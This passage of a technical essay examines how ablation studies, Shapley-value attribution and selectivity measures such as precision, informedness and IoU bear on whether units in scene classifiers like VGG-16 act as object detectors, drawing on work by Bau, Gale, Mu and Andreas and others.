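Someone who thinks a few interpretable units explain a scene classifier's decisions can accept much of this. A concept spread over 10 of 512 units still uses only 2% of the layer. Bau and colleagues never required one unit per concept, and their ski-resort result comes from a group of 20 units.

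Experiments by Bau and colleagues on a network that generates pictures support this answer. They removed 20 units that match trees from a generator trained on outdoor views of churches, and more than half of the tree pixels disappeared. In the examples they show, the other objects stayed intact, and the network filled in parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. They could also add doors to buildings by activating 20 door units. Groups of this size can therefore control a concept without much visible effect on others, at least in a generator. But some tree pixels remained, so the 20 tree units didn't carry the whole concept.

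The answer is less convincing if a concept needs 50 of 256 units, as Fong and Vedaldi found for most kinds of concept in classification. If snow, mountain, house and tree each took up ten units of their own, the network would need 40 to recognise a ski resort, yet 20 units preserve most of its accuracy on that class. Each concept may need only about five units, or the network may recognise most ski resorts from part of the information. Another possibility is that the concepts share units. The set would then still be small, but a strong response from one of its units wouldn't reveal which concept was in the photograph.

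## First point of dispute: what removing units can show

Both supporters and critics of the object-detector view rely on ablation, but a fall in accuracy is easy to overinterpret. Suppose setting 20 units to zero stops the network from recognising ski resorts. This shows that the rest of the network, as trained, cannot recognise ski resorts from the values it now receives, but not that each of the 20 units matters or what the units respond to. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on language models, makes the general point that researchers can establish a causal effect without resolving what the representation means.

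A unit can be important to a class without counting in favour of it. Suppose a photograph scores 10 for "ski resort" and 8 for "snowfield", and a unit that responds to houses lowers the "snowfield" score by 3 without affecting the "ski resort" score. Removing the unit raises "snowfield" to 11, so the classifier no longer labels the photograph correctly. The house unit would then rank as important to ski resorts only because it counts against a similar scene. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) reports that removing units can help some classes in a small network for handwritten digits. Removing one of the 20 units in the network's first hidden layer lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7.

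### Necessary and sufficient sets

The ski-resort experiment tested whether 20 units were necessary for recognising the class and whether they were sufficient by themselves. The two ideas are linked, since a set is necessary exactly when the remaining units are not sufficient. The whole layer is trivially both, so the finding is interesting only if the set is small. Running both tests on one set can give four results:

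| After removing the set | With only the set left | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition fails | Recognition survives | The set carries the information, and the other units have no full copy of it |
| Recognition fails | Recognition fails | The set works only together with other units |
| Recognition survives | Recognition survives | The set and the other units each carry enough information |
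| Recognition survives | Recognition fails | The set adds little that the network needs |

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, with hidden layers of 250, 500, 250 and 500 units. They ranked the units in each layer by how much information their outputs carry about the class. The network could not classify at all without a particular set of about 70 units in the third layer, and it worked almost normally when those were the only units left in that layer. In the fourth layer, 100 units were enough for full accuracy, yet the network kept some ability to classify until about 250 were removed.

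Showing that the 100 units are sufficient does not show that the network uses them to make its decisions, because other units in the layer carry much of the same information and the decisions may depend on those instead. The two tests agreed for the ski-resort units, so in this respect conv5_3 looks more like the third layer of the CIFAR-10 network than the fourth.

### When two units do the same job

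Suppose two units detect snow and the classifier needs only one of them to recognise a ski resort. Testing units one at a time gives each an importance of zero, although removing both destroys recognition. Retesting after every removal, as in the AlexNet experiment, helps only after one of the pair has been removed, and the first round of tests gives no reason to remove either.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) classifies the ways in which components of a language model combine, using names from logic. In an OR gate either input is enough, in an AND gate only both together are, and in an ADDER gate each input adds a share. The AND gates in that model almost always joined components with different functions, while the OR gates usually joined functions in nearby layers. A scene classifier could contain all three kinds. In the following table, 1 stands for normal recognition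 and 0 for none:

| How two units combine | Neither left | One left | Both left | Drop from removing one | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| ADDER | 0 | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing credit, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for players in a cooperative game. For unit *i* it is

*φ*(*i*) = (1/*n*) Σ [*V*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *V*(*S*)] / C(*n* − 1, |*S*|)

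where *n* is the number of units and *V*(*S*) is the network's performance with only the units in *S* working. The sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*. The term C(*n* − 1, |*S*|) counts the sets of the same size as *S*, so that every size has equal weight.

With two redundant units, there are only two sets to which unit 1 can be added. Adding it to the empty set raises performance from 0 to 1, and adding it to the set that contains unit 2 doesn't change performance. Both counts, C(1, 0) and C(1, 1), equal 1, so *φ* = ½ × (1 + 0) = ½. By symmetry, unit 2 also gets ½, and the two values add up to the network's full performance.

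The Shapley value therefore gives credit to redundant units that one-at-a-time removal misses, but it cannot distinguish them from units that work only together. In the AND case the two gains are 0 and 1, which again average to a half. Removing the pair as well as each unit separately tells the cases apart. The drop from removing both, minus the sum of the two single drops, is 1 for OR, −1 for AND and 0 for ADDER. Twenty units form only 190 pairs, so this test would take little compute for the ski-resort units.

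Shapley values also divide credit among redundant units. If ten units are exact copies and any one of them is enough to provide a total value of 1, each has a Shapley value of 0.1. All ten would rank below an unrelated unit with a value of 0.2, although together they contribute five times as much.

### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied the formula to Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They included all 17,216 filters that come before the final scores, and removed a filter by fixing it at its mean output. An exact calculation would have to test every possible set of filters, and the number of sets has more than 5,000 digits. So they put the filters in random order, removed them one by one, and recorded how much accuracy changed each time. The average drop in accuracy from removing a filter, taken over many random orders, is an estimate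 of its Shapley value. To save time, they stopped each run once the network barely worked, and concentrated the sampling on filters whose place in the top 100 was uncertain. The calculation still took 21 hours on 100 machines.

Removing the top 10 filters cut accuracy on new images from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 filters at random did not change accuracy. The top 20 make up about one in 860 of the network's filters, so a large network can depend on a tiny share of its units.

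However, this result doesn't explain any particular decision. Many of the most important filters are in early layers and respond to white rather than black, or to vertical stripes rather than smooth surfaces. A network that has lost such basic information will do badly on zebras, police vans and dumbbells alike. To explain why the network labeled a photograph "zebra", we need filters whose removal affects zebras much more than other classes.

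Ghorbani and Zou looked for these using accuracy on one class as the measure. They first excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. For each of the four classes they present (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell), removing the top 40 of the remaining filters greatly reduced accuracy on that class but barely changed overall accuracy. One of the zebra filters responds to diagonal stripes. One dumbbell filter responds to dumbbell-like shapes and another to people with visible arms, who often appear in photographs of dumbbells. Accuracy on "carousel" was 20% without the top 10 filters and 8% without the top 20. When Ghorbani and Zou instead chose the filters by neuron conductance, a rival method based on gradients, accuracy was 64% and 40%. They tested each class on only 25 photographs, so 8% means that two were classified correctly.

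Excluding the generally useful filters partly guarantees that overall accuracy will hold up. In a scene classifier, a tree unit that supports forests, parks and ski resorts contributes to overall accuracy, so the same rule might exclude the shared units that the first view expects to find. Recognising a zebra also still requires the excluded filters, so the experiment tests only whether the 40 class-specific filters are necessary, not whether they are sufficient.

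Neuron Shapley can also overlook redundant filters, despite the even split in the two-unit example. Inception-v3 breaks down once about 10% of its filters have been removed at random, so nearly all the credit comes from the first tenth of each random order. Suppose that removing a certain filter from the working network always lowers accuracy by the same amount, *d*. The filter falls in the first tenth of an order 10% of the time, so its Shapley value is about 0.1*d*. If it has an exact copy, accuracy drops only when both are in the first tenth, which happens about 1% of the time. The one removed later gets the credit, and each is later in half of those cases, so each gets about 0.005*d*, a twentieth of the credit of a filter without a copy. This calculation is rough because a real network gets worse gradually before it fails, but it shows that the method depends on how many removals a network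 can withstand.

### Removing units in growing groups

Amjad and colleagues preferred cumulative ablation, which removes more and more units without putting any back. They reasoned that most networks have more units than they need, so removing a single one often has a negligible effect. Meyes and colleagues found the same pattern even in a digit network whose two hidden layers had only 20 and 10 units. Removing two units together did more damage than removing each separately and adding up the damage.

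Such an excess can appear in accuracy measurements even when the units do not duplicate each other. Suppose "ski resort" leads the next-best class by 5 points, and three unrelated units each contribute 2 points to this lead. Removing one unit leaves a lead of 3 and removing two leaves a lead of 1, so the label stays the same. Removing all three puts "ski resort" 1 point behind, and the label changes. All the damage appears at the third removal, although each unit contributes the same amount. Recording the scores as well as the labels would reveal the separate contributions.

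The order of removal also matters. Amjad and colleagues ranked units by how much information their outputs carry about the class. When they ranked the units of all layers together, removing the least informative ones did more damage than removing units at random. When they ranked each layer separately, the least informative units were usually the safest to remove. Units in early layers individually carry little information about the class, so a combined ranking removes them first, even though later layers depend on them. This supports the suspicion that combining layers contributed to the negative correlation that Morcos and colleagues found between selectivity and importance. However, the results were unclear for networks trained with batch normalisation, and all the networks were fully connected.

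The information a unit carries about the class can also be a poor guide to its importance within one layer. Amjad and colleagues give an example with two units, each on or off, where the correct class is "yes" if exactly one is on. If all four combinations are equally common, neither unit reveals anything about the class by itself, but together they determine it. Fixing either one at zero reduces accuracy to chance. Removing single units therefore shows that both matter, while a search for selective units would miss them.

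### What to put in a removed unit's place

Removing a unit means replacing its output with another value, because the next layer still needs a number as input. Researchers have used four main replacements: zero, the unit's mean output, its output for a different input, and a constant chosen to harm the network's performance as little as possible. The choice can change the result considerably.

Amjad and colleagues point out that fixing a unit's output at a single value is the same as deleting the unit and adjusting the constants in the next layer. If the fixed value is *c* and the unit's weight to a later unit is *w*, the later unit's constant changes by *w* × *c*. Fixing the output at zero therefore leaves the later constants unchanged, although training set them to suit the unit's usual output.

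Consider a background unit whose output is between 8 and 10 for every photograph. A later unit combines its output *a* with the output *s* of a snow unit:

max(0, 0.5*a* + *s* − 4)

On a snowy photograph with *a* = 9 and *s* = 3, the result is 3.5. Setting *a* to zero gives max(0, −1) = 0, so the snow response disappears. Setting *a* to its mean of 9 leaves the result at 3.5. Zeroing the background unit makes it look essential for detecting snow, even though it carries almost no information about the photograph.

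*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two sources of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information the unit carried about the input. Spoofing is the damage from false information in the replacement value, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or react in a way it never did in training. Zeroing a snow unit on a picture of a ski slope does both, because it removes the evidence of snow and gives the later layers a value that normally means there is no snow.

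Their own method, optimal ablation, uses the constant that keeps the network's average loss as low as possible, where the loss measures how far its answers move from those of the intact network. Let *g*(*a*) be the average loss with the unit fixed at *a*, and let *a*\* be the value that minimises it. If a replacement *A* is chosen without looking at the current input, its expected loss is the average of *g*(*A*). An average cannot be lower than the minimum, so

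average of *g*(*A*) ≥ *g*(*a*\*)

This rule applies to zero, the mean and a value from a randomly chosen input. None of them contains information about the current input, so any loss beyond *g*(*a*\*) must come from spoofing. Zeroing therefore tends to exaggerate how much a network depends on the removed unit. The proof concerns average loss, and accuracy on one class can behave differently because a misleading value might push more photographs towards that class.

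Li and Janson measured the difference in the language model GPT-2-small, on a task of completing sentences with the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 33.0% as much as using the mean, and 17.7% as much as using values from other inputs. So about nine tenths of the damage from zeroing such a component came from the zero itself. These percentages may not hold for conv5_3, because GPT-2's components add their outputs to a shared running total, which VGG-16 does not have.

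In a test of sufficiency, the same bias makes the remaining units look weaker than they are. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that maintaining good performance required keeping more components when the rest were set to zero than when they were replaced with the mean. In one test, Li and Janson kept 1,000 connections of GPT-2-small and replaced the rest. The loss with optimised constants was 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with values from other inputs. The ski-resort experiment tested 20 of 512 units by setting the other 492 to zero, so it probably understates what the 20 can do.

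#### Why zero can be the better choice

For networks like VGG-16, setting a unit to zero is not always the worst way to remove it. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their mean did more damage, so they used zero. Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce this in general. Zero did less damage in their networks trained with dropout on small greyscale images, especially in the second layer, but the mean was sometimes better in networks trained with weight decay.

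A likely reason is that many units in these networks output zero most of the time. If a snow unit outputs 10 at 5% of positions and 0 elsewhere, its mean is 0.5. Replacing its output with the mean puts a weak snow signal at every position of every photograph, which the network would never normally encounter. Zero is at least the unit's most common value. For the background unit that is always active, zero is the abnormal value and the mean is closer to its usual output.

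The mean and the optimised constant also depend on the photographs used to calculate them. If these all show ski resorts, the snow unit will be replaced with a value typical of ski resorts. That value supplies the information the experiment is supposed to remove, so the unit will look unimportant. A fair test of what distinguishes ski resorts has to include photographs of other scenes in the calculation.

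#### Values the network has never encountered

Replacing a unit's output with its output for a different photograph avoids unusual values for that unit, but it can still create unusual combinations of values across units. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two units whose normal values fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the edge of the circle, but taking the first value from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside it, 1.41 from the centre. The problem disappears only if the normal values fill a rectangle, so that every value of one unit can occur with every value of the other. Snow and mountain units do not vary independently in this way.

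Unusual combinations can activate units that are otherwise inactive. In one example by Grant and colleagues, a unit computes max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₃ − *x*₄). The network has four natural inputs, two from each of two classes, and the sum for these is 0, 0, −1 and −2, so the unit never responds. The experimenter then adds the average difference between the classes to an input from class B, hoping to turn it into class A. This gives the values (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), whose sum is 0.5, so the unit responds, and this alone changes the answer to class A. The answer therefore depends on a unit that no natural input activates, even though the experiment appears to confirm that the network normally uses the average difference.

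Such a change is harmless if the later weights cancel it out, because it then cannot affect the answer. Grant and colleagues suggest reporting how far an intervention moves the values from their normal range, and checking which later units it switches on or off. In VGG-16 this would mean looking for units in the first two fully connected layers that respond only after the ablation. The check matters most when 492 units are set to zero, because that state is far from any that occurred in training.

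### Ruling out general damage

A network may also fail on a class because the intervention has disrupted it more generally. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of language models, controls for this by removing a direction that failed its earlier checks, as well as those that passed. If removing the failed direction changed the model's behaviour just as much, the effect would not be specific to the direction under study.

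The ski-resort result already includes some evidence of this kind, because removing the 20 most important units hardly affected accuracy over all classes. Removing 20 random units would be a fairly weak control, because many units already output zero on most photographs and removing them there changes nothing. A better control would remove units that rank low in importance but match the top 20 in average output on ski-resort photographs and in the size of their weights to the next layer. If the classifier still recognised ski resorts without those units, general disturbance would be an unlikely explanation.

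*Xeno-Interpretability* also recommends separating the search for candidate units from the test of their causal effect, as Bau and colleagues did by using different photographs for each.

### How the units combine

Each conv5_3 unit feeds into the first fully connected layer through 49 × 4,096 = 200,704 weights, so 20 units have about four million. Ablation cuts all of a unit's connections at once, so even a clean ablation shows their joint effect but not how the later layers use them.

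Suppose removing the snow unit and removing the mountain unit each lower accuracy on ski resorts. The network might treat the two as separate evidence and add them, or one fully connected unit might respond only when both are active. Snow might also count only in the lower half of the photograph, and mountains only in the upper half. These are different ways of recognising a ski resort, but all are compatible with the same ranking of units.

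*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of interpretability research, distinguishes studies of individual neurons from studies of circuits, in which the connections between components are essential to the explanation. A circuit study here would cut single connections. An experimenter could replace the snow unit's output only where it enters one fully connected unit, or only at certain positions, and leave it unchanged everywhere else. These experiments would more directly test the claim that the network breaks scene recognition into simpler parts, because they would show how it recombines them.

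### Why one photograph got its label

The Shapley value shows how a result for a class can differ from an explanation of one photograph. It is additive by definition, so if a performance measure is the sum of several others, a unit's value for that measure is the sum of its values for the others. Accuracy on a class is an average over photographs, so a unit's value for the class is the average of its values for the individual photographs. A value of 0.1 for "ski resort" could mean that the unit contributes 0.1 to every photograph, or that it contributes 1 to a tenth of them and nothing to the rest.

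The same calculation can use a single photograph, with the score for its label as the measure of performance. For conv5_3, it would involve 512 units instead of 17,216. The result would still depend on the replacement value, and it would divide credit among the units without showing how they interact.

Redundancy makes the effects of removing units especially hard to interpret for a single photograph. Suppose a picture shows snow and a row of ski lifts, and either would be enough for the label "ski resort". Removing only the snow units leaves the label unchanged, and so does removing only the units that respond to the lifts. The label still depends on the two sets together, but an experimenter can discover this only by removing both, and has to suspect the second set before testing it.

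Another approach starts with the evidence in the picture. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers, chooses a visual cue and removes it separately at different depths of the network. In the ski-resort photograph, one could remove the values for the snowy area in an early layer, then separately in later ones. If the label changed only when the values were removed before a certain layer, the network would have passed on the information it needed from that area by then. This would show that the decision depended on the snowy area, and up to what depth, without assuming which units carry the information.

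## Second point of dispute: whether a unit's label is right

Removing a unit can show that the classifier needs it to recognise ski resorts. To claim that the classifier recognises them by their snow, we also need to know that the unit responds to snow. The label "snow" would be too broad if the unit responds only to groomed ski runs, and too narrow if it responds to anything pale and smooth.

Precision and hit rate help to tell these errors apart. Precision is the share of photographs showing the concept among those that activate the unit. The hit rate is the share of all photographs showing the concept that activate the unit. A unit labelled "snow" that responds only to pistes would have high precision but a low hit rate, because it would miss snowy streets and forests. If it responded to pale surfaces in general, it would have a high hit rate but low precision, because bedsheets and clouds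 would also activate it.

### The butterfly unit

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), Gale, Martin and colleagues conclude that networks trained to classify images do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They recorded the outputs of about 5,200 units in AlexNet's last three hidden layers for 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. Then they compared several measures of selectivity on the same units.

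Their main example is a unit in the first fully connected layer that prefers monarch butterflies:

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the 60 most activating photographs that belong to the class | 0.98 |
| Class selectivity | The index of Morcos and colleagues, based on average outputs | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate, at the threshold where the difference is largest | 0.82 |

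This unit counts as a butterfly detector by the standard that Zhou and colleagues set in 2014, a precision above 75%, because 59 of its top 60 photographs show butterflies. Gale and colleagues object that the data contain 1,241 butterfly photographs, so those 59 amount to a hit rate of only 5%.

That figure is less damning than it looks, because only 60 photographs pass this threshold, and even a perfect unit would have a hit rate of 4.8%. The precision of 0.98 is the real problem, because it covers only those 60 photographs and leaves out the other 1,182 butterflies. Of all the butterfly photographs, 72 (5.8%) do not activate the unit at all.

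A stricter measure is the percentage of a class's photographs that activate a unit more strongly than any photograph outside the class. The best unit in the three layers scored 8% for butterflies, so at least one photograph of something else activated it more strongly than the other 92% of butterfly photographs did. A single mislabelled photograph could cause a low score. Still, no unit came near 100%, a score researchers had found for some units in small recurrent networks trained to recall lists of words.

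Different measures can also give different labels for the same unit. In one test, volunteers looked at pictures that a generator network had produced to activate a unit as strongly as possible, and said whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. For one unit in the last convolutional layer, they all said yes and named "dogs". The photograph that activated this unit most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the unit's average output was highest for the class "monitor". At least 80% of the volunteers saw a common object for only 4.3% of the units in that layer, compared with 59.3% of the output units. The volunteers were told to answer "no" to shared colours, shapes and textures, so the test leaves out many units that network dissection would have matched to a concept.

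### Why 99% of the responses can be wrong

Gale and colleagues also report that the unit with the highest informedness (0.91), another butterfly unit, has a false-alarm rate above 99%. The lowest false-alarm rate they found for any unit was 96%.

They define the false-alarm rate as the share of photographs outside the class that exceed the unit's threshold. Under this definition, 99% is impossible. Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and the hit rate cannot exceed 100%, so a score of 0.91 requires a false-alarm rate of 9% or less. The reported figure is in practice the share of activating photographs that do not show a butterfly, which is how the researchers interpret it in their results. (Even this share could not be above about 98% for a unit with that score, since 1,241 of the 721,536 photographs show butterflies. The discrepancy is too small to affect the argument.)

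This share depends heavily on how rare the class is. With *h* for the hit rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *π* for the proportion of photographs that belong to the class,

share of activating photographs outside the class = *f*(1 − *π*) / (*f*(1 − *π*) + *hπ*)

For unit 150, the airplane unit in VGG-16, a balanced accuracy of 85.6% means that *h* is 85.6% and *f* is 14.4% if it is equally accurate on both sides. The following table keeps these rates fixed and changes only the proportion of airplane photographs:

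| Photographs that show an airplane | Activating photographs without one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14.4% |
| 10% | 60.2% |
| 1% | 94.3% |
| 0.2% (2 classes in 1,000) | 98.8% |

In the last row, about 99% of the photographs above the threshold are false alarms, although the unit is as accurate as in the first row. A unit can therefore be fairly accurate and still produce the false alarms that Gale and colleagues report. The butterfly unit's informedness of 0.82 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 91%, so by this measure it recognises butterflies better than unit 150 recognises airplanes.

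Gale and colleagues acknowledge that whether this makes the unit a detector is partly a question of terminology. Under one definition they consider reasonable, there must be a threshold at which the unit responds to most photographs of the class and most of its responses are to that class. With a hit rate of 85.6% and airplanes making up two of the 1,000 classes, the airplane unit would need a false-alarm rate below 0.17% to qualify, far less than the 14.4% assumed here.

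Later layers combine the outputs of many units, so no single unit has to be that reliable. When the airplane unit exceeds its threshold, the odds that the photograph shows an airplane rise by a factor of 0.856 / 0.144, or about 6. If four units had the same accuracy and made their errors independently, all four responding together would raise the odds by a factor of about 1,250, and the probability of an airplane from 0.2% to 71%. Real units in one layer probably share many errors, so the gain would be smaller. Still, a unit can contribute a lot to the right answer even if it is wrong most of the times it responds.

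A label's reliability also varies with the photograph. Most pictures of ski resorts contain snow, so even a mediocre snow unit will usually be right when it responds to one. If it responds to a picture of a kitchen, it is much more likely to be wrong. An explanation that names a unit's concept is therefore least trustworthy when that concept is unexpected in the picture, which is also when the explanation would be most informative.

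### Bus units in scene classifiers

Gale and colleagues extended their test to networks trained on Places365, including VGG-16. They chose the units in conv5_3 that network dissection had labelled "bus" and ran 100,000 ImageNet photographs through the network, including 300 from the classes "school bus", "trolleybus" and "minibus". Here they calculated precision on the 100 most activating photographs.

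| IoU with "bus" | Precision | Average output, buses | Average output, other photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 53% | 157.6 | 15.2 |
| 15% | 45% | 131.9 | 16.1 |
| 8% | 24% | 101.7 | 17.5 |
| 7% | 19% | 75.5 | 12.5 |
| 6% | 12% | 62.8 | 9.1 |
| 4% | 12% | 59.3 | 8.1 |
| 4% | 8% | 54.0 | 5.9 |

None of the seven units reaches 75% precision, and 92 of the weakest unit's top 100 photographs belong to other classes, which supports the critics. But buses make up only 0.3% of the photographs, so a precision of 53% is 177 times the rate expected by chance, and even 8% is 27 times. Precision also falls steadily as IoU falls, which suggests that in this network IoU is a reasonable guide to how far to trust a label. The usual 4% IoU cut-off includes units that "bus" describes poorly.

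In GoogLeNet trained on the same scenes, IoU is a worse guide. The 17 bus units have precisions between 0% and 41%. The one with the highest IoU, 17%, has a precision of 27%, while another with an IoU of 13% has a precision of 6%. In a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the bus unit with the highest IoU has no buses among its top 100 photographs.

The test probably underestimates precision, because each ImageNet photograph has only one label. If a bus stands behind a traffic light in a picture labelled "traffic light", the bus unit's response counts as an error. Nobody looked through the photographs counted as errors to see how many contained buses, which would also be a simple way to find out what else the units respond to.

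Gale and colleagues suggest that units like these respond to unknown features that are only weakly correlated with the object. A row of large windows, for example, is more common on buses than on most other things. This would also explain why removing a selective unit does the most damage to the matching class, so the ablation results do not show whether the right label is "bus" or "row of windows".

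### Measures that cannot tell a good label from a bad one

The butterfly unit looks selective or unselective depending on the measure, and researchers have mostly not agreed on which measures to use. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 of them, based on the premise that a correct label should score higher than one that is too specific or too general.

They illustrate the problem with pictures of six animals (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that responds only to the pets. Precision and hit rate mean the same in the table below as in the rest of this section. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the unit's output, so they call the first column "recall" and the second "precision".

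| Label | Precision | Hit rate | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Precision cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal", and the hit rate cannot distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Only IoU singles out the correct label.

Two tests extend this idea to real units. The Missing Labels Test removes a random half of a concept's labels, which makes the concept too specific, and the Extra Labels Test makes it too general. A measure fails if its score hardly changes. Only five of the 18 measures pass both tests: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score (which combines precision and hit rate) and the area under the curve of precision against hit rate. The researchers describe passing as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable measure.

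One of the measures that fail is the mean activation difference, a unit's average output on photographs with the concept minus its average on the rest. It can barely change even when many of the concept's labels are missing. In an invented example, a snow unit outputs 10 on each of 100 snowy photographs and 1 on each of 9,900 others, so the difference is 9. Deleting the "snow" label from 50 of the snowy photographs leaves the average for the labeled ones at 10 and raises the average for the rest to only 1.05, so the difference is still 8.95. The IoU, with a threshold between 1 and 10, falls from 100% to 50%.

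These results bear on much of the evidence for object detectors. Network dissection uses IoU, which passes the tests. But the workers who named each unit's theme in 2014 saw only its most activating image regions, and so did the raters who later accepted 71% of the automatic labels in one layer. Neither group could have detected a label that was too general. A rater who saw only the top photographs of unit 208, the unit for people wearing hats, would have good reason to accept the label "person".

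Balanced accuracy has the opposite weakness. If half of the airplane photographs lost their label at random, unit 150's hit rate would stay at 85.6% and its false-alarm rate would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point. So its score would hardly change if the unit actually responded to a category twice as large as airplanes. Informedness, the measure that makes the butterfly unit look fairly good, is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so it would not detect a label that was too specific either.

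Balanced accuracy and informedness do not depend on how rare a concept is, so they allow units for rare and common concepts to be compared. For the same reason, they barely change when a few thousand photographs without the concept's label also activate the unit. IoU and correlation do drop in that case, but they are low for any imperfect unit for a rare concept. Reporting the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the concept's frequency separately would avoid having to choose between these measures.

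### Labels made of several concepts

Even with a good measure, researchers can only give a unit a label that is on their list. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, made the list much longer by joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They examined the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365.

Like network dissection, their method starts with the 0.5% of positions where each unit is most active and with photographs in which people have marked 1,105 concepts. It keeps the ten concepts with the highest IoU and combines each with other concepts, as in "water OR river". It then keeps the ten best combinations, adds another concept to each, and repeats this step up to a limit of ten concepts per combination.

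The average IoU rose from 5.9% with one concept to 9.9% with ten. A rise was expected, because a longer formula can always do at least as well as the shorter one it contains. The formulas matter more for what they show about individual units. For example, network dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 5%. The longer formula adds pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts but excludes football fields, and its IoU is 17%. The unit seems to respond to sports fields in general, so "bullring" was far too narrow. Tracing a "baseball field" decision to a "bullring" unit would have been confusing, even though it makes sense for a unit that responds to sports fields to contribute to that decision.

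Single labels also make units look more alike than they are. "Pool table" was the best single concept for 15 units and "house" for 12. With three concepts per formula, 97% of the labels belonged to only one unit.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and their formulas by hand. They judged 40 units (31%) to be polysemantic and 88 to be meaningful. The meaningful ones fell into three groups:

- 50 units had formulas whose concepts belong together, such as towers or kinds of bathroom.
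- 28 had formulas whose words seem unrelated but whose images share a visible feature. One matched "cradle OR bus OR fire escape" and appears to respond to vertical rails, for which the list had no entry.
- 10 responded to a special case of a concept, such as water that is not blue.

The 31% could be too high or too low. The search adds a concept whenever it raises the IoU, so a few stray concepts may make a coherent unit look polysemantic. A person who searches a set of images for a common feature may also find one that is unrelated to the unit's response. The vertical rails are a plausible explanation, but testing them would require new pictures of rails on other objects.

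#### The best possible formula

Keeping only ten formulas in each round makes the search manageable, but the best formula may be an extension of one that the method discarded early. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) presents an algorithm that avoids this problem. For every partial formula, it calculates an upper limit on the IoU that any extension could reach. If this limit is below a score that another formula is certain to reach, the algorithm can safely drop the partial formula and all its extensions. The search takes about 1.6 hours per unit, roughly as long as the original, and the result is provably the best among the formulas that the method allows.

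The older search had missed the best formula for 9% of units in a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161, a much deeper network. But among the ResNet-18 units where the two searches disagreed, the average IoU rose only from 7.3% to 7.7%, so poor searching is not the main reason the labels fit so loosely.

Two formulas can have the same IoU but different meanings. For one unit, the older search produced "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", and the new algorithm produced "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The first formula implies that the unit would not respond to a ball pit in a dining room, but no photograph in the collection shows one, so nothing supports that part of the label. Flowers appear in dining rooms, so the images can confirm the second formula.

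An IoU near 10% is also hard to interpret by itself. Suppose a unit's active region covers 10,000 pixels and its IoU with a formula is 9.9%. If the formula also covers 10,000 pixels, only 18% of the active region fits the label, so the label is mostly wrong. If the formula covers 101,000 pixels, the entire active region may fit, and the label is merely too broad, because the concept often occurs without strongly activating the unit. The mean IoU reported in these studies does not distinguish between these cases.

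### Changing the photograph to test a label

All the evidence so far consists of correlations in unaltered photographs. A label also implies that adding the concept to a photograph or removing it should change the unit's output and any decision that depends on that output.

Mu and Andreas used their formulas to make such predictions about the network's answers. In ResNet-18, the last convolutional layer connects almost directly to the scores, so the weight between a unit and a class measures how much the unit counts towards that class. They looked for units with a large weight and a questionable formula, then edited a picture by hand to exploit the formula.

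One important unit for "swimming hole" responds to water that is not blue. Making the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole changed the network's answer to "grotto". A unit that contributes to "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer from "corridor" to "clean room". This happened with the igloo in many sizes and positions, though not when it was very small. Pasting a cradle into a picture of a street to produce "fire escape" was less reliable.

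Blue water also produced "grotto" in several other scene classifiers. Mu and Andreas plausibly take this as a sign of bias in the training photographs, but it makes the example weaker evidence about the unit. The other networks do not contain this unit, so the colour of the water may also influence ResNet-18 in ways that don't involve it. The igloo did not have the same effect in the other networks, which fits better with a peculiarity of one network's units. Even so, pasting in a white dome without ice would have been a useful control, because the unit might respond to smooth white surfaces, which clean rooms and igloos share. Mu and Andreas warn against treating such labels as causal proof that a network encodes a concept.

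#### Searching for a label with generated images

The most recent method, *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), labels units without a fixed list of concepts. A language model proposes a label, an image generator produces five pictures of it, and the method measures how strongly the pictures activate the unit. Over ten rounds, the language model sees the scores of earlier labels and proposes a better one. On average, a quarter of the final labels came from this loop rather than from the ImageNet class names it starts with.

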